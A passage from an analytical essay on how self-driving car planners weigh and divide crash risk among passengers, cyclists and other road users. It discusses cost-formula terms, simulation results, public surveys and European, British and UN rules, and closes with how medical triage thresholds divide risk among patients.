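4. It discards trajectories above a maximum acceptable risk, provided that others remain.
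5. It selects the remaining trajectory with the lowest cost.

### Estimating each person's risk

The planner generates trajectories by varying the car's speed and its distance to the left or right of its route two seconds ahead. A neural network then predicts other road users' movements from up to two seconds of their past positions and an image of the road layout. For each tenth of a second ahead, it gives a most likely position and a bell-shaped distribution around it. The probability of a collision is the part of that distribution that overlaps the space the car plans to occupy, adjusted for the other road user's shape.

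The harm model starts from the change in speed that a crash forces on each party. For road user A in a collision with road user B, this is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root gives the speed at which they meet, and the masses determine how much of it each one absorbs. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 15 metres per second hits a cyclist from behind, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg and are moving at 5 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6.

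The planner converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

The researchers fitted the coefficients to American crash records, separately for people inside vehicles and for vulnerable road users. The coefficient c_area depends on which side of a vehicle is hit. H is the probability of an injury at or above level 3 on a standard medical scale, and the planner uses it as a measure of severity. The researchers deliberately avoided ranking death against lifelong disability, and they left out age, gender and damage to property.

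Each road user's risk on a trajectory u is the highest value that probability times harm reaches during the two seconds:

Rᵢ(u) = max over t of pᵢ(u, t) × Hᵢ(u, t)

The planner takes the maximum of the risks at successive moments because they mostly concern the same possible collision, and adding them would count that collision many times.

Expected harm is only one way to reduce a range of outcomes to a single number. A manoeuvre with a 1 in 2,000 chance of an injury of severity 1 has an expected harm of 0.0005 but a worst case of 1. Its value at risk at the 99.9% level is 0, because harm occurs less than once in a thousand times, while the average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes is 0.5. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) compares these four measures and finds that the ranking of trajectories depends heavily on which one a designer uses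 and where the designer sets the limit. Choosing a measure is therefore part of deciding who bears the risk.

### The maximum acceptable risk

The cap, R_max, works as a strong preference. If at least one drivable, collision-free trajectory stays below it, the planner chooses among those by weighing risk against travel time and comfort. If none does, it minimises the risk cost alone.

In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car comes up behind a slow scooter on a country road with trucks approaching. Without a cap on risk, the car overtakes because the time saved outweighs the added risk. With R_max set at 10⁻⁷, it stays behind, without needing a specific rule about overtaking scooters. This works only if the planner looks far enough ahead. With a horizon of one second instead of two, it cannot properly assess the danger before the car has pulled out.

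A cap on individual risk can also protect someone from a rule that minimises total harm. In the four-manoeuvre example, the highest individual risk is 8 under A, 5 under B, 4 under C and 9 under D. A cap of 6 rules out A and D, and the planner chooses C because its total risk is lower than B's. But all four manoeuvres exceed a cap of 3, and a planner that then minimises total risk will choose A. Tightening the cap from 6 to 3 would double the cyclist's risk from 4 to 8. A real car could usually wait behind the cyclist, but the same problem can arise whenever waiting is also dangerous.

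Geisslinger tested several caps in 2,000 simulated scenarios and added up the severity of all the injuries. The total fell from 15.21 without a cap to 12.00 with a cap of 10⁻⁵, then rose to 12.73 at 10⁻⁶. He attributes the rise to the simulated road users' failure to react when the car slows or stops. The caps hardly changed how the harm was divided between the car and everyone else.

*Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023) makes a first attempt to find a suitable risk limit by comparing self-driving cars with other means of transport. The approach draws on the risk-benefit analysis that regulators use to approve medicines. However, limiting the risk of each manoeuvre does not limit a person's total risk. If a thousand cars a year overtake a cyclist, each at a risk just below a cap of 10⁻⁵, that cyclist's expected harm is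 about 0.01 a year, which on the planner's measure of harm means roughly one serious injury a year for every hundred such cyclists.

### Four principles in one formula

Among the trajectories that remain, the planner compares costs. The part of the cost that concerns risk is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − (w_B / n) J_R

where n is the number of road users and each w is a weight. The terms are:

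- **Total risk:** J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n, the average risk.
- **Equality:** J_E = the average difference |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users.
- **Worst-off:** J_M = (the largest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1.
- **Responsibility:** J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each rᵢ is at least 0 and less than 1.

The four manoeuvres can supply the total-risk and equality terms if each person has a single risk figure:

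| Manoeuvre | Risk to passenger / cyclist / other driver | J_B | J_E | Sum at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 8 / 1 | 3.33 | 4.67 | 8.00 |
| B | 5 / 5 / 5 | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| C | 4 / 4 / 3 | 3.67 | 0.67 | 4.33 |
| D | 9 / 1 / 1 | 3.67 | 5.33 | 9.00 |

With the total-risk term alone, the planner chooses A. Moving from A to C raises J_B by 1/3 but lowers J_E by 4, so the planner chooses C over A once the equality weight exceeds one twelfth of the total-risk weight. Moving from C to B raises J_B by 4/3 and lowers J_E by 2/3, so once the equality weight is more than twice the total-risk weight, the planner chooses B, even though B is worse than C for all three people.

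A designer who wants an equality term should keep its weight below half the total-risk weight, so that the two terms together never favor endangering someone at no benefit to anyone else. This limit holds because raising the safest person's risk by a small amount d adds d/n to the total-risk term and takes at most 2d/n off the equality term. At equal weights, three people with risks of 4, 4 and 0 give a cost of 5.33, while risks of 4, 4 and 1 give 5.00, so the planner would choose the option that endangers the third person.

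The worst-off term measures the severity of the worst possible injury, regardless of its probability. It therefore differs from the highest individual risk, which was the reason for preferring C in the previous section. A trajectory with a one-in-a-million chance of an injury of severity 0.9 scores worse on this term than one that is certain to cause an injury of severity 0.8. The researchers included the term because probability times harm can be the same for a likely bruise and an unlikely death. The exponent γ shrinks the term so that it does not swamp the others, which include probabilities that are usually tiny, but it does not change which trajectory scores best on it. Geisslinger acknowledges that the term can lead a car to accept much more probable injuries to avoid slightly worse but very unlikely ones. The largest Rᵢ would be a better measure for protecting the person most at risk.

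The responsibility term discounts each person's risk in the total in proportion to that person's responsibility for the danger. If there is no equality or worst-off term and only the passenger bears responsibility, r, then A has a cost of (10 − r)/3 and D has a cost of (11 − 9r)/3. D has the lower cost once r exceeds one eighth, so a fairly small degree of responsibility is enough to move most of the danger from the cyclist to the passenger. Giving the other driver the same r does not change this result, because that driver's risk is 1 in both manoeuvres.

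An equality term works against this shift, because D is the least equal of the four manoeuvres. For D to rank above C, r must exceed 2.8 times the ratio of the equality weight to the total-risk weight. Since r must stay below 1, the planner cannot choose D once that ratio reaches 5/14, or about 0.36. A designer who wants both equal risk and users to bear the risk of their own trips has to decide which matters more.

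The division by n in front of J_R is Geisslinger's amendment. The 2022 paper prints the term without it, although the total-risk term is an average. Without the division, if there were three road users, anyone whose responsibility exceeded one third would have a negative weight in the two terms combined, and the planner could lower its cost by endangering that person. The researchers say explicitly that they want to avoid this, and the amended formula does.

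Averaging causes another problem because the planner weighs the average risk against travel time and comfort. In manoeuvre A the average risk is 10/3. If seven more people stand nearby at no risk, the average falls to 1, while the time saved by passing stays the same. The car could therefore be more likely to endanger the same cyclist just because safe bystanders are present. The cap limits this effect, but adding up the risks instead of averaging them would remove it.

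### What the simulations found

The Munich group ran its planner through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations, some recorded from real traffic and others invented to be dangerous. The researchers compared their "ethical" planner with a selfish one, which minimises only the car's own risk, and a standard one with no risk terms. In the 2022 test, they weighted all the principles equally, purely as an illustration. Vulnerable road users faced much lower peak risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one, while the car's peak risks were about the same. But the total injury harm to people outside the car in simulated crashes was similar under both planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

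Geisslinger later repeated the comparison with weights from a survey (0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off). He also tested each term alone. The figures below show total harm over all 2,000 scenarios, where a harm of 1 is the worst possible injury to one road user. Third parties include vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Car | Third parties | Vulnerable road users | Total |
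|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

The selfish planner did less than half as much harm to vulnerable road users as the standard one, since a car that avoids crashes to protect itself also spares the people it would have hit. Switching from the selfish planner to the ethical one cut their harm by more than half, from 3.41 to 1.50. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the self-driving car, whose own harm rose by 0.51. But subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users from the third-party total shows that harm to other third parties, mainly people in other vehicles, rose by 1.07, from 3.16 to 4.23. Most of the added harm therefore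 fell on people who had not chosen to ride in the self-driving car. A few crashes could reverse these differences, so they are weak evidence about who would bear the added harm if planners protected cyclists on real roads.

The ethical planner did only slightly less harm to vulnerable road users than the planner that minimised total risk (1.50 against 1.58), and slightly more harm overall. Most of the protection seems to come from counting everyone's risk and accounting for how easily people without a vehicle around them are hurt. Using the equality term alone protected vulnerable road users best, but it raised total harm by more than a third compared with the total-risk planner. Using the worst-off term alone did more harm to vulnerable road users than the selfish planner did, which is a strong reason not to rely on a measure that ignores probability.

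The totals are a poor guide to how often such cars would crash in ordinary traffic. The winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% to 50% of its scenarios, depending on the phase. In the Munich tests, other road users followed fixed paths and never braked or swerved to avoid the car. The researchers therefore left out the responsibility term, which makes little sense where only one party can prevent a collision. They also had not tried the planner in a real car. On one core of a laptop processor, it needed about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory, or 0.27 seconds for a hundred, which is too slow for a planner that must replan every tenth of a second. Estimating the risks took almost all the extra computing time, and the ethical cost terms took about 0.1% of it.

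A change that lowers total harm can still shift risk onto some road users. In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) modified the Munich design by improving the prediction network and penalizing trajectories with a high total risk. In 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, total harm fell from 22.35 under the original method to 18.16, but harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suggest they may have given the new penalty too much weight. Because they changed the prediction and the cost formula together, their results are not enough to determine which change was responsible.

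### Counting the car's risk, other people's or everyone's

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (February 2026), Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues tested a simpler choice about whose risk to count. The egoistic planner counts only the risk to the self-driving car, the altruistic planner counts only the risk to other road users, and the collective planner averages the two. They ran the planners in 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 involving merging traffic and 65 recorded on an American highway.

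The collective planner reduced the risk cost for each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, and raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. These percentages have different baselines, so they aren't enough to establish that the total fell, but Tolksdorf and colleagues also report that the collective planner's overall risk was equal or lower in every comparison. At the T-junctions, the car travelled about as far under either planner, roughly 52 metres on average.

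The altruistic planner had the worst overall results. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently make others much safer than the collective planner did. At the T-junctions, it also travelled a shorter distance and came closer to other vehicles on average. This is evidence against giving the user's safety no weight, but not against giving it less weight.

For the four manoeuvres, the egoistic planner would choose A, where the passenger's risk is 1, and the altruistic planner would choose D, where the others' risks add up to 2. The collective planner would also choose A, because averaging the car's risk with everyone else's ranks the manoeuvres in the same order as adding the risks up. The collective planner may reduce risk for other road users as a group, but it does not prevent a cyclist from bearing most of the remaining risk.

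Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for estimating risk only from the car's point of view. A self-driving car should allow for the possibility, for example, that a driver has not noticed it in the blind spot. Their collective planner does this by estimating how well others can predict its movements. When others could predict them well, it merged into a narrow gap between two vehicles, and when they could not, it slowed down and took a larger gap behind both vehicles. Their criticism about uncertainty is fair, but they are wrong to claim that the Munich planner also ignores differences in severity, because its harm model uses each party's mass and protection.

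Like the Munich tests, the study is weakened by road users who do not react. A simulated driver who has not noticed the car cannot swerve into it in surprise, so the simulation cannot show whether allowing for that driver's unawareness prevents crashes. The researchers also set how unaware the driver was by hand, and they measured the planners' own risk estimates rather than injuries.

In *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argue that the Munich planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly oppose one another. Conflict between principles is not a flaw in itself, since the weights are meant to settle it. The objection about context is stronger when applied to the worst-off term. Rawls was concerned with the people whom a society's institutions leave worst off, whereas this term concerns the most severe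 injury that might occur in the next two seconds.

### What is known about robotaxis in service

Noah Goodall's *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) describes a Google patent with an explicit calculation of this kind. A self-driving car is waiting behind a truck that blocks its view of a traffic light. Moving into the left lane would improve its view but create a small risk of a crash. The patent multiplies a penalty of 20,000 for being hit by an oncoming vehicle by a probability of 0.01%, which gives 2. Changing lanes would also be certain to interfere with a planned right turn, so the penalty for that, 50, counts in full. In this example, the inconvenience weighs 25 times as much as the risk of the crash.

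The patent shows that Google's engineers had considered weighing risks with explicit numbers, but it does not establish what software the company's cars run. Geisslinger notes that the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise have published reports on their safety concepts, largely voluntarily. Such a report may not show how the software weighs a passenger's risk against a cyclist's. He proposes that regulators require companies to disclose how they meet ethical requirements, but adds that disclosing code would help only if people could interpret it. A neural network that drives well may have no separate term for equality or responsibility that a company could disclose.

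Watching a car drive would not easily show how its planner divides risk, either. Geisslinger found that the selfish and ethical planners usually chose almost the same path and that the difference became clear only over many scenarios. In some situations, however, the best positions under the total-risk, equality and worst-off terms were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds. He suggests that a regulator could use such situations to test a company's cars without seeing the code.

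### Where the method breaks down

Every term in the formula depends on the estimates of probability and harm, and an error in either can change who bears the risk. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to total risk and equality and ignores the other terms. With the correct figures, it chooses C. If it underestimates the cyclist's probability of a collision by half, the cyclist's risk appears to be 4 under A and 2 under C. The formula then gives 4.00 for A and 4.33 for C, so the planner chooses A, the lower value, and exposes the cyclist to an actual risk of 8.

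Such errors are realistic. Tolksdorf and colleagues found that the Munich group's prediction network often made physically impossible predictions and understated the uncertainty in the first moments ahead, so they used a simpler model in those cases. Geisslinger points out that the network also assigns some probability to places where a vehicle cannot drive, which makes it underestimate the probability of a collision on the road. The planner does not model errors in detecting or locating people. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, every term omits that person's risk, so changing the weights cannot correct the error.

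The harm estimates are also incomplete. The car has no data on how many people are in another vehicle, where they are sitting or what safety equipment they have. Because the formula assigns one risk to each road user, a bus with forty passengers counts the same as a car with one. The published formula also has no input for the self-driving car's own occupants, so the planner would protect an empty robotaxi as if somebody were inside. Operators could easily correct this for their own vehicles and should, because otherwise pedestrians would bear risk to protect a car with nobody in it.

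Responsibility is the hardest quantity to estimate. The planner calculates the area that each road user can reach without breaking a traffic rule. If a possible collision lies outside that area, the planner treats that road user as responsible. It also assigns a small amount of responsibility to every motor vehicle according to its mass, and some to any driver who could have prevented the collision, such as one who runs into the car in front. The researchers did not settle how much responsibility to assign to each kind of violation.

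If the planner holds the cyclist half responsible, perhaps for riding outside the permitted lane, it counts only half of the cyclist's risk in the total. The equality weight must then exceed a quarter of the total-risk weight, instead of a twelfth, before the planner prefers C to A. Yet breaking a rule is poor evidence of moral responsibility, as Kauppinen's misdirected marathon runners show. A driver may also cross the centre line to avoid someone whom the self-driving car's sensors cannot detect. The planner would then give the driver's risk less weight for a manoeuvre that protected someone else.

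## Who sets the weights for road risk

Someone must set weights before Geisslinger's planner can choose between a cyclist and a passenger. One possible source is public opinion, and Geisslinger took one set of weights from a survey. Another is the market, since companies have reason to build what their customers want. The state could also set weights, but European regulators have so far forbidden a few without prescribing any.

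### Asking the public

The largest attempt to measure public opinion is the Moral Machine, an online game that Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed in *The Moral Machine Experiment* in 2018. A self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the player decides whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another. The scenarios vary nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether they are passengers or pedestrians. More than two million people made about 40 million choices. They most strongly favoured humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones and the young over the old. Their preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak. Answers varied by region, and the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of mainly Asian countries.

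The players were volunteers, and most were young, male and college-educated. The game also made them choose between kinds of people. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let respondents say that a car should treat the two sides equally, most preferred that to favouring people by age, sex or status. Even a perfect sample of the world's population could not have supplied a planner's weights, because every death in the game is certain. A planner cannot infer from someone's choice to save five people rather than one whether that person would let a car double one person's small risk to halve the risk to five others.

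In December 2021, researchers gave 1,807 adults in Germany a task much closer to a planner's. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could drag it left or right to any of 99 positions. The researchers told participants that a collision was very unlikely, that moving closer to one side made a collision on that side more likely, and that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle position minimised the total chance of a collision. Each participant judged one of 29 versions of the scene, which had either one to five people in each of the other cars or a cyclist on one side.

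Participants left the car almost exactly in the middle when the cars on either side carried one person each. Otherwise, on average, they moved it towards the car with fewer people, and further as the difference in numbers grew. Some had to imagine riding in the self-driving car, so any move away from the middle raised their own risk of dying. Their choices did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw an empty car. In a follow-up with 108 of the participants, 99 correctly said that the middle was safest for the passenger, so misunderstanding does not explain the result.

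To see who bears the risk of such a move, suppose a car with one passenger drives between a car carrying five people and a car carrying one.

| Position | Chance of hitting the car with five | Chance of hitting the lone driver | Passenger's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 |
| Nearer the lone driver | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 × 6 + 4 × 2 = 14 |

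*All figures are per million passes.*

Moving over saves lives on average and raises the passenger's risk slightly, but it doubles the lone driver's risk. Cyclists nearly always travel alone, so a rule that favours fuller vehicles will tend to move risk on to them. In the experiment, participants gave a cyclist a little more room than a car with one person in it, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.088), and they moved closer to the cyclist as the car on the other side filled up. But every collision was fatal for everyone, so the experiment cannot show how much extra room people would give someone less protected in a crash. The lives were also imaginary, so participants gave up nothing by being generous, and the researchers suggest repeating the test with participants' money at stake.

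### What a majority can justify

The researchers who ran the German experiment think such judgements could guide a car's software. People make them before a particular situation arises, when they are less tempted to favour themselves. A planner trained on a representative sample's answers might count as carrying out something like a general agreement.

Majority approval does not mean that everyone consents. In the German sample, 93% had a driving licence and 78% drove at least twice a week. Nobody was under 18 or over 69, although children and old people also walk near traffic. If most drivers approve a rule that moves risk on to cyclists, they have mainly agreed to a risk that other people will bear. A contractualist would ask whether any cyclist could reasonably reject the rule, which an average of 1,807 answers does not show.

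Surveys are more useful for choosing among distributions that leave no group worse off than it is now. For example, it is reasonable to ask people how much extra total risk is worth accepting to protect whoever is most exposed. Surveys can also show whether the public will tolerate a rule justified on other grounds.

### What buyers want

People may not want to buy a car that behaves the way they think cars should. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reported six online surveys of nearly 2,000 Americans. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its single passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents were happy for other people to buy such cars, but preferred that their own car protect its passengers. They also disliked a law that would require the sacrifice. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median likelihood of buying a self-driving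 car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it.

A company whose cars treat everyone's life alike risks losing customers to one whose cars protect their owners first. Suppose a self-protective car spares its owner 1 unit of risk a year and puts 3 units on other people. Each buyer does better by choosing it, whatever the others do. But if everyone chooses it, each person on average avoids 1 unit, takes on 3 from other people's cars, and ends up 2 units worse off.

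This pressure may be weaker in practice than the 2016 surveys suggest, because the survey questions involved certain death. In Geisslinger's simulations, replacing the selfish planner with the ethical one raised the harm to the car by only about 6%, and the German participants were willing to accept some added risk for others' sake. Customers also cannot easily compare weights that companies don't publish. They can notice a slow or jerky ride, so a company has a commercial reason to care how much time and comfort passengers lose to caution. The cyclist pays for neither car, so the sale gives the company no reason to weigh the cyclist's risk correctly.

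### Letting owners choose

In *The Ethical Knob* (2017), Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor proposed that each user should set the weights. A dial running from altruistic through impartial to egoistic would determine how much the passenger's life counts relative to other people's. This would leave a moral choice with a person, as ordinary driving does, and respect the reasonable disagreement about risk that Thoma describes.

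Patrick Lin had already objected to adjustable ethics settings in 2014. He argued that a company that offers an egoistic setting cannot pass all the responsibility to the customer, because the company designed it. The customer may also be in a worse position than an ordinary driver, since someone who selects the setting in advance cannot plead a split-second reaction. In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller added that owners would face the dilemma in the example above. Most would choose to protect themselves, which would make everyone less safe. Gogoll and Müller therefore argued that the state should require a single setting that minimises risk for everyone.

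Their conclusion is right about the egoistic half of the dial, where the user takes safety from people who had no part in the choice. The altruistic half is less objectionable, because an adult travelling alone may accept extra risk for a stranger's benefit. But it would be wrong to accept that risk on behalf of a child in the back seat. An altruistic setting also might not achieve much, because Tolksdorf and colleagues' altruistic planner did not consistently make others much safer than an impartial one.

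### German and European rules

EU law already limits how these weights can be set. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. When some risk to human life is unavoidable, the system may not weight people by their personal characteristics or give lower priority to protecting people outside the vehicle than to protecting those inside. The system's strategy for avoiding collisions should also take road users' vulnerability into account.

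Germany adopted both prohibitions first. In 2017, its ethics commission, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, ruled out any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another. It also states that people involved in generating mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved. This last requirement is close to Kauppinen's user-first default and clearly protects someone on the pavement. It is less clear whether it protects a cyclist, who takes part in traffic but creates little of the danger. The commission's members could not agree on a consistent justification for the rule.

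The German parliament enacted only part of this in 2021. The act requires a car's accident-avoidance system to reduce harm, put human life first and ignore personal characteristics. It contains no general ban on offsetting victims against one another and no duty to protect the larger number of people. A 2022 decree added the rule against ranking the safety of people outside the car below that of its occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" after von Hugo's promise to save the passenger.

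*How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* criticises the German act for leaving these dilemmas largely unregulated. It argues that the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights requires a public decision, and that this duty may favour protecting the larger group. Car software also needs more precise instructions than a human driver, so the law would have to contain numbers. The case for a public decision is strong, but a rule for choosing between two groups would rarely apply, while the weights that determine how closely a car passes a cyclist apply every day. The act does not set those weights either.

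The ban on personal characteristics is hard to apply because some of them affect the risk of harm. An old pedestrian, for example, is more likely than a young adult to die in the same collision. A planner that included age in its harm estimates would account for this by giving old people more room, but it would also be using a personal characteristic. The Munich researchers left age out. This approach is simple and hard to abuse, but it makes the planner underestimate the danger to old people.

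In 2020, an expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed a stricter test in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The group recommended that no category of road user face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional driving, and that automated vehicles behave more carefully around vulnerable road users to reduce existing inequalities. It treated dilemmas as part of the continuous distribution of risk in traffic. It offered no formula for resolving them and wanted the public to help work out the principles.

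Its test for each category did not become law. The 2022 regulation defines unreasonable risk as an increase in the *overall* risk to occupants and other road users, compared with a manually driven vehicle in similar conditions. Under that definition, a large gain for passengers can cancel out a loss for cyclists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the rules in March 2026, mainly for automated valet parking, but did not change these provisions.

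### Britain's draft principles

In June 2026, the British government came closer to a test of the risk to each group of road users. Its consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets out ten draft principles for deciding whether a self-driving vehicle is safe enough to authorise. Under Principle 6, vehicles should improve road safety for all, which includes minimising risk to occupants and other road users and avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Under Principle 7, they should interact safely with everyone, particularly those most at risk in a collision.

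The four manoeuvres show how much the wording matters. Suppose each one represents a fleet's whole record, and human drivers again expose each person to a risk of 6.

| Test | A (1 / 8 / 1) | B (5 / 5 / 5) | C (4 / 4 / 3) | D (9 / 1 / 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No increase in overall risk | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| No increase for any group | Fails: cyclist | Passes | Passes | Fails: passenger |
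| No disproportionate increase for any group | Unclear | Passes | Passes | Unclear |

Fleet A raises only the cyclist's risk. The draft does not define "disproportionate". A may pass if the word means large compared with the overall benefit, but it fails if the word means out of line with what happens to everyone else, because the other two people's risks fall sharply. In the same document, the government explains that better overall safety should not come at the expense of any group, which would exclude A. Deleting "disproportionate" would make the principle match that explanation.

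Principle 6 protects occupants too, so it also casts doubt on D. A car that always put its user at risk before anyone else could satisfy the EU's rule about people outside the vehicle and still breach the British principle.

The principle allows very unequal gains. A fleet that cut passengers' risk by 90% and cyclists' by 1% would comply, because it would increase nobody's risk. A company could also hide an increase by defining the groups broadly. If deaths fell from 100 to 60 among pedestrians but rose from 20 to 30 among motorcyclists, vulnerable road users as a whole would look safer. The government cites figures from Waymo showing 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers have, and 82% fewer with cyclists and with motorcyclists. A fleet with that record could easily pass even the strict version of the test, so the ban on increases would do little to control how it divided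 the remaining risk.

One respondent to an earlier call for evidence and one participant in the government's public workshops suggested a numerical standard, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined for three main reasons:

- British trials are too small to show with statistical confidence whether a fleet has met such a target.
- A fair benchmark is hard to set, because safety varies between types of road and some police forces' collision data are unreliable.
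- Collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle in the first place.

These are good reasons not to make authorisation depend on a collision rate, but weaker reasons for having no numbers at all, because a regulator can test how much room a car gives a cyclist before the car carries any passengers.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), from the industry body for transport technology, supports the draft. By early December, the government did not appear to have published a final text.

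### What the rules leave to makers

The new United Nations rules follow a similar approach. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted them in June 2026. Manufacturers must show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent human. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) lists two regulations. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July that one of them, No. 185, will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object, so it cannot be in force before the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the draft, explains that it relies on a "safety case", a structured argument from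 evidence that a vehicle is safe enough, instead of a single performance figure.

A safety case leaves much of the judgement to the company that writes it. Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for residual risk, taking into account accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the technology. A company could therefore set the equality weight low enough that its planner chooses manoeuvre A, or high enough that it chooses C. Neither choice breaks the EU's rules on whose life counts, although the cyclist's risk is twice as high under A as under C. Those rules are also hard to enforce by watching the car, because a planner that illegally favours its passenger would choose A as well.

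A regulator could sensibly limit how a car behaves rather than write weights into law, because the same weight has different effects in planners with different cost terms, and a neural network may have no separate weight to inspect. Britain's Highway Code already advises drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 miles per hour, and under the first draft principle, self-driving vehicles should follow the Code. Regulators could add similar limits for other common situations, such as the speed at which a car may pass a parked van that could hide a child. Companies could then design their planners as they liked, but a public body would have decided how much of the risk they may put on people outside the car.

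## How triage thresholds and priority scores divide risk among patients

Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Nurses do it when patients arrive at hospital, and symptom checkers and chatbots increasingly do it before a patient has spoken to anyone. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. A car can move a few inches towards one person or another, but a triage system usually has to choose between a few actions, such as sending someone to hospital or advising them to stay at home. The system therefore divides risk through the threshold at which its advice changes.

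### The exchange rate inside a threshold

Suppose a system estimates that a caller has a probability p of having an emergency. If the caller stays at home, the expected cost is p × c(FN), where c(FN) is the cost of a false negative, here a missed emergency. If the caller goes to hospital, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c(FP), where c(FP) is the cost of a false positive, here a needless visit. Hospital is the better advice when

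(1 − p) × c(FP) < p × c(FN)

which rearranges to

p > c(FP) / (c(FP) + c(FN))

If one missed emergency counts as nine needless visits, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%.

The formula also shows what trade-off a hospital has accepted by choosing a threshold, even if nobody there ever discussed it. At a threshold t, one missed emergency counts as much as (1 − t)/t needless visits, which is 1 at a threshold of 50%, 19 at 5% and 99 at 1%.

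Thresholds that come from a statistical rule also imply how many false alarms count as much as one missed case. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index*, tested a score that uses blood pressure, heart rate and level of consciousness to predict which injured children will die in hospital. Of 333,995 Korean patients aged 18 or under, 240 died. A common way to pick a cut-off is the Youden index, which maximises the share of deaths the score catches plus the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Catching one more death raises the first share by 1/240, while one more false alarm lowers the second by only 1/333,755. For a single cut-off covering the whole group, the index therefore treats a missed death as equal to about 1,391 false alarms. Choi and colleagues rejected the Youden index for triage because it still missed too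 many of the children who died.

### Who pays for each error

The patient bears nearly all the harm of under-triage. Over-triage takes the patient's time and money and may lead to unnecessary tests, and it delays everyone else who is waiting. Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026) warn in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* that over-triage can worsen the crowding that harms other patients. If the user is the person asking for advice, the other patients in the queue are third parties.

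The right threshold therefore depends on whose harm is counted. Suppose a missed emergency does 100 units of harm to the caller, and a needless visit does 1 unit to the caller and 4 to the other patients waiting. Counting only harm to the caller, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. Counting harm to everyone, it is 5/105, or about 4.8%. An assistant that considers only its user will send in callers whose risk lies between those figures, but a service responsible to all patients will not. An insurer that pays for visits but not for missed emergencies has a reason to set the threshold much higher than either.

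It isn't obvious that the interests of the people in the queue should prevail. Someone with a 3% chance of an emergency may have far more at stake than any one person who waits a few minutes longer. On the view that Kauppinen adapts from Voorhoeve, short delays to people with sprained ankles would not outweigh that risk, however many people were delayed. But in a crowded department the delay may fall on someone having a heart attack, and then it counts in full. The harm to the queue also varies with the time of day. If it falls from 4 units to 0.5 on a quiet night, the threshold that counts everyone's interests drops to about 1.5%. A fixed threshold does not adjust for this, so it puts more risk on the people in the queue when the queue is longest.

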